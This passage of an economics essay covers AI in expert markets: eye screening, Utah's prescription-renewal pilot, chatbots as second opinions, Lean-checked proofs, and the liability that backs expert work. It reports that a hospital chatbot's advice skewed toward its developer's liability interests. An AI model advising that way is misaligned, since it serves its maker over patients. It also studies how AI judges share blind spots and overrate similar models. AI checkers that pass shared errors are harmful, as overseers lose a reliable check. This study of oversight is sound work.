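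Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 have the disease. The AI refers 87 of the 100 to an eye doctor and misses the other 13. It also refers 84 healthy people. The eye doctor will identify those 84 false alarms within weeks, but the 13 missed patients won't find out until their sight deteriorates or a later test finds the damage. A clinic that judged the AI by what eye doctors report back would think it too cautious and might never hear about the missed cases, which are the more harmful errors.

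The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts legal liability for the AI's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed. Adoption was still slow. Wu and colleagues searched US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for AI eye screening, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The data missed some tests, and use has probably grown since. Accepting liability removes only one obstacle, because a clinic also needs a camera, trained staff and enough paying patients.

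### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting an AI renew prescriptions. The state relaxed its rules for the company Doctronic, whose chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chatbot can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to one of the company's doctors.

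The pilot covers only 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days (Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*) but may not start or change a treatment. The rules require doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each drug category and a random 10% after that, according to Fortune (2026).

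If doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. But if one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed the patient, 250 reviews would contain no such case 78% of the time. The reviewers also see the patient's answers on the day of the renewal, but not what the drug does over the next 90 days.

Doctronic had told regulators that its AI agreed with doctors 99.2% of the time, but that figure came from 500 urgent-care cases, not prescription renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Acting alone, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions in every 100 requests against a doctor's judgement. The sample was small, and some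 of the doctors who disagreed may have been too cautious. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. The rules therefore allowed the AI to work more independently than it did at that stage. In June 2026 the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and to preserve doctors' oversight.

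Doctronic has accepted the legal risk, which gives it a reason to be careful. It bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI and holds it to the same standard as a doctor, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". However, its pricing may discourage it from referring patients to doctors. According to Medical Economics (2026), it charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit if the AI does not clear the request, so each referral costs the company money.

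The pilot may help patients even if the AI makes more mistakes than a doctor would. Medical Economics reports that the state considers delayed renewals a major reason for missed doses. Without the $4 renewal, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may go several weeks without treatment.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Far more people get medical advice from chatbots than from supervised systems like Utah's. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

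It is less clear that the advice improves their decisions. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 people, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Participants read about a medical problem, named possible causes and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were no better than the other participants at choosing what to do. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

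The models in that trial date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, and real patients know their own symptoms better than participants know a written case. Even so, the gap resembles the one between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it. A chatbot's accuracy when tested alone does little to predict what a patient will do with its advice.

People's heavy use of advice they cannot easily check seems to conflict with the prediction that they will supervise AI closely when they bear the loss themselves. Price and access explain part of this use. In the earlier example, where correct work was worth 100 and an unnoticed error cost 400, an unchecked AI had to be right 85% of the time to compete with a human who charged 50. For someone who cannot get or afford an appointment, the alternative is doing nothing, so the AI has to be right only 80% of the time. If the question is about a mild rash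 and a mistake would cost 100, the AI has to be right only half the time.

Many people may also ask a chatbot first and then see a doctor, who in effect checks the advice, though OpenAI's figures do not show how many. Those who never see a doctor bear the loss from bad advice, but that makes them careful only if they can trace the loss to the advice. Someone who waits three days with appendicitis because a chatbot suggested indigestion will probably make the connection, but someone who delays having a mole checked for a year on a chatbot's advice may blame bad luck. No doctor, insurer or regulator will have a record of that conversation.

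## Can clients use AI to check human experts?

Some patients ask a chatbot for advice before seeing a doctor and can use its answer as a second opinion. Car owners can check a mechanic's quote the same way, and clients can check a lawyer's bill. Cheap checks like these could narrow the knowledge gap that lets human experts mistreat their customers. Phone maps already narrow it for taxi passengers by letting a stranger in Athens follow the route and notice a detour. But a diagnosis is harder to check than a route, and experts may change what they say once they expect clients to check it.

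### How second opinions deter cheating

Suppose a mechanic earns 2 by doing a small repair honestly, and 4 by doing the same repair and billing for a big one. If customers refuse half of all recommendations for big repairs, exaggerating earns only 2 on average, so the mechanic gains nothing from it. But customers who need the big repair then also refuse it half the time. A second opinion helps customers decide which recommendations to refuse.

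Checking cannot end cheating as long as it costs something. If every mechanic were honest, nobody would bother to check, and mechanics could then cheat safely. In theory, cheating settles at the level where a check is just worth its cost. If visiting a second garage costs €20 and a needless repair costs €200, checking pays only if at least 10% of expensive recommendations are needless. An AI check that costs €1 pays if at least 0.5% are needless, or 1% if it catches only half of the needless repairs. Even a check that misses many needless repairs can therefore reduce cheating if it is cheap and rarely raises false alarms.

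Governments and insurers already encourage second opinions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that since 2016 German law has entitled patients to a free one before certain operations that doctors tend to overuse, and that some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who agree to get one. They also describe a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which the option of a second opinion reduced overtreatment. The market as a whole became more efficient only when the second opinion was cheap, which favours using AI to provide it.

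Second opinions can also backfire. When a cheaper rival can fix small problems, an expert may tell every customer that their problem is big, so that none of them learn they could save money elsewhere. The second expert may also be no more honest than the first. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models customers who search for experts, and in it anyone who has rejected one expert accepts an expensive treatment from the next. Asking a chatbot avoids one source of this problem, since the chatbot doesn't sell the repair.

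### Kim's model: why a free check may not help the client

Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, studies a client who decides how thoroughly to check a single expert's recommendation. The expert posts prices for a small and a big repair, diagnoses the problem perfectly and recommends one of the two. If the expert recommends the big repair, the client can buy a test of any chosen accuracy before accepting or refusing. The parameter *k* measures how expensive accuracy is.

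As under the liability rule described earlier, the expert must solve the problem, but the client cannot see how the expert does it. An expert who exaggerates the problem is therefore overcharging, although Kim calls this overtreatment.

In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of problems are big. Solving a big problem is worth 5 to the client and costs the expert 4, while solving a small one is worth 3 and costs 1. A solution is worth 3.5 on average, so a client who learned nothing from the recommendation would never pay enough to cover a big repair. The small repair always costs the client 3. Solving the model for three values of *k* gives:

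| | No check possible | Moderate cost (*k* = 0.1) | Free check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the big repair | 5 | 4.83 | 5 |
| Small problems the expert exaggerates | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Needed big repairs the client accepts | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| Expert earns per client | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Client earns | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without checks, the expert is honest only because the client refuses half of the expensive recommendations. A free check makes those refusals unnecessary, but the expert can then charge the full 5 for an honest big repair, so the client gains nothing.

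If checking costs something, a client facing a price of 5 gains nothing from it and won't check. The expert would then lose half of the big repairs again, so the expert earns more by cutting the price until checking is worthwhile, and the client keeps part of the saving. Kim proves that for any cost above zero and below some limit, both sides do better than they would without checks. The expert must also cheat occasionally, because no client would pay to check an expert who never cheated.

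In this example, the check slightly increases cheating. It helps because clients accept more of the big repairs they need, so counting only the cheating that a second opinion prevents would miss its main effect.

Kim concludes that AI tools probably help both clients and experts, because they make checks cheap but not free. The client's gain is tiny here, though, and the expert's is several times larger. The result that free checks leave the client with nothing assumes a single expert, since competitors would push the price down. The clients in Kim's model also know exactly how often their test is wrong, which few chatbot users do.

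### When customers bring their own diagnosis

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested what happens when customers tell a repair shop what they have found online. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules, as a fall might, so that the laptops showed a black screen and beeped. A website that interprets such beeps listed memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the second. To fix this, a technician only had to open the laptop and push the modules back in.

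Between November 2015 and July 2016, the researchers sent the laptops to 119 shops in five German cities. They emailed each shop beforehand and varied what the customer wrote. Two shops said that they could not repair the laptop. The others charged these average prices:

| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | €38 |
| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €45 |
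| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

A correct guess did not lower the price, and the differences among the first three groups could easily be due to chance. A wrong guess roughly doubled the price, although a single €450 bill accounts for some of the increase (without it, the average is €67). In a later survey, 26 of 30 shops said a wrong guess would probably not make the repair take longer. Shops also claimed unnecessary work in 22% of cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 7% otherwise. Customers did best to say nothing, since they cannot tell whether their guess is right.

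Experts may cheat customers more often when those customers already expect a big problem, because such customers are more willing to accept an expensive recommendation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hyndman and Ozerturk with this result, and a laboratory experiment by Schneider and colleagues found the same pattern.

These customers shared their guess before the shop had made a diagnosis, whereas Kim's client checks afterwards. A car owner who waits for a written quote and then shows it to an AI gives the mechanic nothing to exploit. The experiment doesn't test this approach, and it predates chatbots, which might give more useful advice than "it's the memory". A computer owner who learned that a fall can loosen the memory modules might push them back in without visiting a shop. But telling an expert about a second opinion seems to achieve little. Customers in another German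 experiment who said they had already been to a different repair shop neither paid less nor got better repairs. The dentists in Zurich didn't react to the online second opinion either.

Online ratings were more useful. In 2017, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of laptop to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with below-median ratings charged an average of €60, compared with €43 at better-rated shops. Ratings helped to predict the price even though reviewers mostly wrote about things they could judge, such as friendliness and whether the repair worked. This held only for reviews that Yelp considered reliable. Among those it filtered out, higher ratings went with higher prices, perhaps because some reviews were fake. A customer could therefore use AI to choose a shop as well as to diagnose the fault, if the AI can recognise fake reviews.

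### AI advice in the doctor's office

The best evidence on AI comes from a month-long trial at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Directional AI Advice*). The researchers offered a free chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments, and 17% of these patients used it.

The offer reduced the share of visits that led to a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot, the estimated effects were about six times as large (27 and 16 points). Lower spending on drugs offset higher spending on tests, so total spending did not change.

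These changes matched the pattern of the chatbot's own advice. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to AI developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could face a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, but patients and the health system pay for needless tests. The chatbot's advice therefore reflects its developer's interests, even though the chatbot doesn't profit from treatment as a doctor might.

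Whether patients were better off is unclear. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe, and prescriptions fell most among the doctors who prescribed the most, which suggests that some of the drugs they stopped prescribing were unnecessary. Other patients may have missed a drug they needed. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that could mean either better health or less trust in the hospital. In surveys, they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though they bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as others. Doctors found these patients easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms.

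So far, checking seems to affect only the patients who do it. Patients without the chatbot did not benefit, though they should have if the threat of a check deterred doctors, and doctors' habits were unchanged after the trial. However, only about one in twelve of the participating doctors' patients used the chatbot, which may be too few to make a doctor more careful with everyone.

Most of the evidence on legal services so far is about people who use AI instead of a lawyer, and little of it is about clients who use AI to check their lawyer.

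### Disputes over bills

A bill is easier to check than a diagnosis, because the charges are in writing and there are rules for billing. In one widely reported case, a hospital in California charged $195,628 for four hours of trying to save a man after a heart attack, according to a relative's account in Briefly's *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill*. The first bill listed only broad categories. Once the family had more detail, Claude found that the hospital had charged for both a main procedure and its components, according to Free Press Journal's *How This Family Reduces Hospital Bill By Over 83% Using AI Chatbot*. Medicare's rules would normally reject such duplicate charges, which came to about $100,000. The hospital eventually accepted $33,000.

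Nobody outside the family has confirmed the story, and people who fail to reduce their bills are less likely to make the news. An Arm and a Leg, a show about medical costs, mentioned the case as promising but had not investigated it. Still, checking a hospital bill after treatment is a good use for AI, because a false alarm can't make the patient refuse care they need, and the hospital has to respond to a specific objection.

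Finding a billing error may be easier than getting it corrected. KFF Health News' *A Billing Expert Saved Big After Finding an Incorrect Charge* describes how Sunita Kalsariya, who manages billing at a medical practice, became suspicious as soon as she saw her husband's emergency room bill. The hospital had charged nearly $7,000 for a procedure that never took place. Kalsariya still needed more than a year to get the bill reduced, and in that time it went to debt collectors and she complained to the state's attorney general. An AI could have drafted her letters, but it could not have known from the bill alone that the procedure never happened.

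### When the AI is wrong

A client who cannot judge an expert may not be able to judge an AI either. Suppose doctors recommend an expensive treatment to 100 patients, 10 of whom don't need it. An AI flags 80% of the needless treatments as unnecessary, but also 20% of the necessary ones. If patients refuse every treatment it flags, 8 will avoid needless care and 18 will miss care they need.

If half of the recommended treatments were needless, the same AI would object to 40 needless treatments and only 10 necessary ones. Its objections therefore deserve more weight in trades where cheating is common. Where most experts are honest, the sensible response to an objection is to ask another human expert. In the first example, 26 patients instead of all 100 would need a second appointment, including 8 of the 10 whose treatment was needless.

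An expert who disagrees with an AI may have made an honest mistake rather than cheated. In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023), 576 people played experts and clients. When the experts' diagnoses were right only 70% of the time instead of always, clients got the appropriate service less often and were less willing to buy. An AI that regularly contradicts honest experts could similarly drive clients away.

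Dishonest experts can also adapt, since a check that always misses the same problems is easy to get around. A doctor can put the case to the same chatbot the patient uses, and then recommend whatever it is unlikely to question. In the Chinese trial, that would have meant ordering tests instead of prescribing drugs, though nothing suggests that doctors did this deliberately.

### Why skilled experts may avoid AI

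Clients would have less need to check experts if the experts used AI, but experts may worry that relying on it makes them look incompetent. Erlei and Meub tested this in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*. Each group had three clients and three experts. One expert was skilled and made the right diagnosis 75% of the time, while the two less skilled experts were right half the time. Clients could not see who was skilled. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%, and clients could see who had rented it.

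Over the next 15 rounds, the less skilled experts rented the algorithm 73% of the time and the skilled ones only 45%. When experts could instead pay to improve their own skill by the same amount, the two types did so equally often. A second experiment linked the rental gap to reputation. With only one round left, the gap was small and possibly due to chance. In the longer game, the experts who avoided the algorithm were mainly skilled ones who thought clients would take renting it as a sign of low ability. Only about a third of the clients in that game said they saw it that way, while half thought it suggested high ability.

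The skilled experts' reluctance did little harm in the first experiment, because the algorithm added 10 coins to the client's price and the extra accuracy was worth about the same. If a chatbot costs almost nothing, a client would lose out when a skilled expert refused to use it. But more accurate diagnoses didn't make experts more honest. Those who rented the algorithm were about as likely as other experts to give the cheap treatment after diagnosing a big problem, so their clients would still have had a reason to check.

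## Can AI do the checking, and will people still be able to?

A client who uses a chatbot to check an expert still has to trust the chatbot. If machines could check expert work cheaply and reliably, much of it would stop being a credence good. Mathematics has come closest to such checking.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and came without a readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to read that. The Lean and Mathlib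 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

### What Lean guarantees

In ordinary papers, mathematicians skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A Lean proof must contain enough detail for the computer to reconstruct every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A single invalid step makes the proof fail, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive the rest looks.

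The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, that Alpöge's code compiled without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

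Until recently, writing a formal proof was the laborious part of checking a result. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now check their own results this way.

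### What people still have to read

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement matches the intended claim. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* points out that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. They rely on definitions in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that human experts have checked.

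In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for "natural numbers" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. Proving a true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

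Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

A valid formal proof doesn't show that the written argument beside it is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of an AI changing an argument's meaning while translating it into Lean. In such cases the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but people who learn the argument from the written version may learn a mistake.

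Most work has no formal statement to prove. A lawyer could formally define what it means for a lease to let the tenant leave with two months' notice, but not what it means for the lease to be fair or to suit this tenant. No one can express in formal logic that a patient needed an operation, either.

Software is in between. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a formal model, proved security properties of the model and tested the real code against it. This is worthwhile for a component that many customers depend on. To verify a shop's password-reset link this way, someone would first have to think of requiring that old links expire, and anyone who thought of that could probably have written an ordinary test.

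### When two AIs make the same mistake

Where there is nothing to prove, a second AI can still read the first one's work and give an opinion. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss the same errors, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

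where *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

The two middle values in the table are average correlations between AI judges' mistakes, taken from two studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 0.21 among ten judges, and Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine. Both studies measured mistakes of any kind, so the table only illustrates how much such correlations matter.

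An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

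Suppose an AI gets 100 questions wrong, and a second AI would get 50 of those wrong too. If the second AI approves only answers that match its own, it approves about 30 of the wrong answers when wrong answers match at the 60% rate, and about 17 when they match only by chance. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overrate models less accurate than themselves. Such judges also underrate more accurate models, because they mark a correct answer as wrong whenever their own answer is different.

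In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

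The figure of 0.84 overstates the bias, because accurate models should get high marks and also tend to resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judges were fairly small open models that are now out of date, but even the largest of them showed the bias. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

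Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were worth only 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no panel could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would have done this less than once. In Li, Yu and Li (2026), *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, even 32 judges were worth only about two votes by this measure. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker, more distinctive ones made smaller panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

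These tests asked how short sentences relate to each other, which people often disagree about, so some of the "errors" are defensible. But results were similar for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a client can't tell which one.

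Agreement between judges still helps predict whether their verdict is right. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was not, the second figure being calculated from the published ones. A person who reviewed only the disputed answers would still have to read 681 of the 1,000 and would miss 29 unanimous mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence for this reason.

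That warning applies less to better models. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors, together they miss at most 1%, even if they miss the same ones. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% would also miss 1% together. A checker can also look for outside evidence by running the code, looking up the case or redoing the calculation, but most of these studies tested judgement from memory, where shared misconceptions do the most damage.

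### When AI finds what people missed

AI checkers have also found errors that experts overlooked for years. The Lean kernel is a good example, because it is small and the whole system depends on it. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them. Lean (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find one in July.

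The security company Trail of Bits found a different fault, outside the kernel, while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version used for the Riemann proof. This is one reason to value the separately written checkers that also accepted that proof.

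Separate checkers can accept the same false proof. In July, one made with AI assistance passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of another checker, because the two had unrelated bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) says that Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after the report. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, because he knows of no case in which one caught such an error after the first had missed it. But the other checker's bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected this proof.

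AI then helped to build a better checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision, together with a formal proof that its checking method is consistent. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it can't rule out faults in the software that runs the checker. The Lean community used this checker on the Riemann proof a few weeks later.

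AI finds mistakes in human mathematics too. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

These successes are compatible with the poor results of AI panels. When an AI reports an error, somebody can often confirm it easily. If the error is a bug that lets Lean prove something false, the false proof shows that the bug exists, and a mathematician given an objection to page 400 knows where to look. When an AI reports no errors, there is no specific claim to check, and it may have missed an error because it shares the author's blind spot. So an AI's objections are usually more useful than its approval if the reader can judge them, as a number theorist can with a proof but a tenant often can't with a lease.

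### Do people lose the skill?

People who let AI do the work may lose the ability to judge its mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had started to use AI in colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (margin of error 11% to 47%).

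The study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain part of the drop. It also tested doctors working without AI and didn't measure how well they notice growths that the AI misses, which matters more for checking.

Patients can be better off even if doctors lose some skill. In the bowel trial described earlier, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. If that gain and the Polish loss of 6 points applied in the same hospital, doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in at least three out of ten examinations. The loss would matter most when the system failed, or when a hospital had to judge whether a new version worked well.

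### Who trains the next checkers?

Experienced doctors learned to work without AI before they came to rely on it, but Catalini and colleagues worry more about people who never learn to. A junior lawyer learns to spot a bad clause by drafting and correcting many ordinary leases, work that AI takes over first. If firms stop giving juniors that work, they save money now but will have fewer people able to check AI later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that senior experts worsen the problem by turning what they know into training data for AI.

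A firm has only a weak reason to train its own future checkers, since a trained lawyer can leave for a competitor. Each firm may therefore hope that others will do the training.

In Bauer's model, people also have to review more of the AI's jobs to keep their skill as its failures become rarer. They build skill only by handling failures, and lose it on jobs they don't review. Suppose that handling one failure restores as much skill as a person loses over 50 unreviewed jobs. If the AI fails 10% of the time, people have to review 17% of the jobs to keep their skill. If it fails 2% of the time, they have to review half, and at 0.5% they have to review 80%. Yet under the decision rule for checking, they should stop once failures are rare.

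The problem is probably easier than the model implies, because people also learn from good work, and a trainer doesn't have to wait for the AI to fail. An employer could plant errors in a tenth of the jobs that juniors review and tell them afterwards what they missed. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice with AI to help people master skills faster. A trainee could check 50 invented leases for flaws in a week and get the answers immediately, which is the kind of feedback that helped people in the dot-counting experiment.

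There is little evidence so far that junior training is collapsing. Catalini and colleagues argue from theory rather than employment data. Bauer cites a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard as a reason for caution. It found no effect of generative AI on earnings or hours in Denmark and ruled out effects larger than 2%. American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025, and law firms still take on summer students, nearly all of whom use AI.

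But none of these figures measures what juniors learn. A student who spends the summer correcting AI drafts may become a better checker than one who wrote first drafts without AI, or may learn only to approve work that looks professional. Employers could find out by giving both kinds of student the same flawed contract and counting the errors each catches.

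## Can liability, warranties and insurance make up for hidden quality?

A client who cannot check an expert's work, and does not trust an AI to check it, can ask the seller to pay if the work turns out to be wrong. Liability worked better than any other rule in the laboratory markets described earlier, but the experimenters made it impossible for sellers to leave a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it applies only after someone notices the harm and proves who caused it.

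### How a promise can replace a check

Suppose two companies sell contracts drafted by AI, and an error costs the customer 400. One company gets 2% of its contracts wrong and the other 10%, but customers can't tell which is which. If both promise to pay for every error, the promise costs the first company an average of 8 per contract and the second 40. Customers then only have to compare prices, and the reliable company can charge less as long as its AI costs less than 32 extra per contract to run.

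A promise to pay for errors works only if errors lead to payments. The customer has to notice the error, prove it, and show that the seller caused it rather than the customer's own instructions. The seller also needs enough money to pay. Suppose customers notice half of all errors, can prove 60% of those, can trace 80% of the proven ones to the seller, and find the seller able to pay 90% of the time. They are then paid for only 22% of errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9). The promise costs the reliable company 1.7 per contract and its less reliable rival 8.6, a difference of about 7. If reliability costs 10 more per contract, the reliable company loses on price, even though its customers would avoid losses of 32 from errors.

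The seller could make up for the missing payments by promising about 1,850 per error, or 4.6 times the loss. That would encourage customers to look for errors, but it might tempt some to cause them with misleading instructions. The promise is worthless if the seller can't afford to pay or a court won't enforce it.

### Bauer's three ceilings

Bauer works out when a seller of expert services can make a large enough promise. If a failure costs the client *v*, and the client can prove it with probability *θ*, full compensation requires a promise of at least

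*v* ÷ *θ*.

The promise must also stay below what the seller can pay and what the courts will enforce. Bauer calls all three constraints "ceilings", although the one that depends on proof is a minimum.

The amount of agreed damages that courts will enforce varies widely by country. American courts generally enforce only a reasonable estimate of the loss, so Bauer sets their limit at about one times the loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer uses a multiple of three for England but considers anything from 1.2 to 4 plausible. German courts usually can't reduce a penalty that two businesses negotiated individually, so Bauer uses a multiple of ten for Germany.

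The chance of proof depends partly on who checks the work. If the client's AI makes the same mistakes as the seller's, it will not find them. Bauer writes the chance of proving a failure as

*θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*),

where *θ*₀ is the chance with an independent checker and *κ* is the share of failures that are common errors. The overlap *ξ* measures how far producer and checker rely on the same underlying model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

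Bauer expects *κ* to rise as AI improves, because better models lose their individual mistakes faster than their shared ones. In the worst case, every remaining failure is a common error. The seller can then promise enough only if

*ξ* ≤ 1 − 1 ÷ (*Mθ*₀),

where *M* is the lower of the two limits, expressed as a multiple of the loss. With a *θ*₀ of 0.85 and a loss of 100,000, this gives:

| *M* | Largest promise | Overlap the promise can tolerate |
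|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | None |
| 1.2 | 120,000 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 0.76 |

Even with a fully independent checker, the seller has to promise about 118,000, so a limit of 100,000 is too low. With an overlap of 0.5, the chance of proof falls to 0.425 and the seller has to promise 235,000.

Keeping better records of what the AI did would raise *θ*₀ but would not stop a checker from making the same mistakes as the producer. Bauer therefore recommends requiring reviewers to use a model from a different company, trained on different data. The benefit would be limited, because accurate models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

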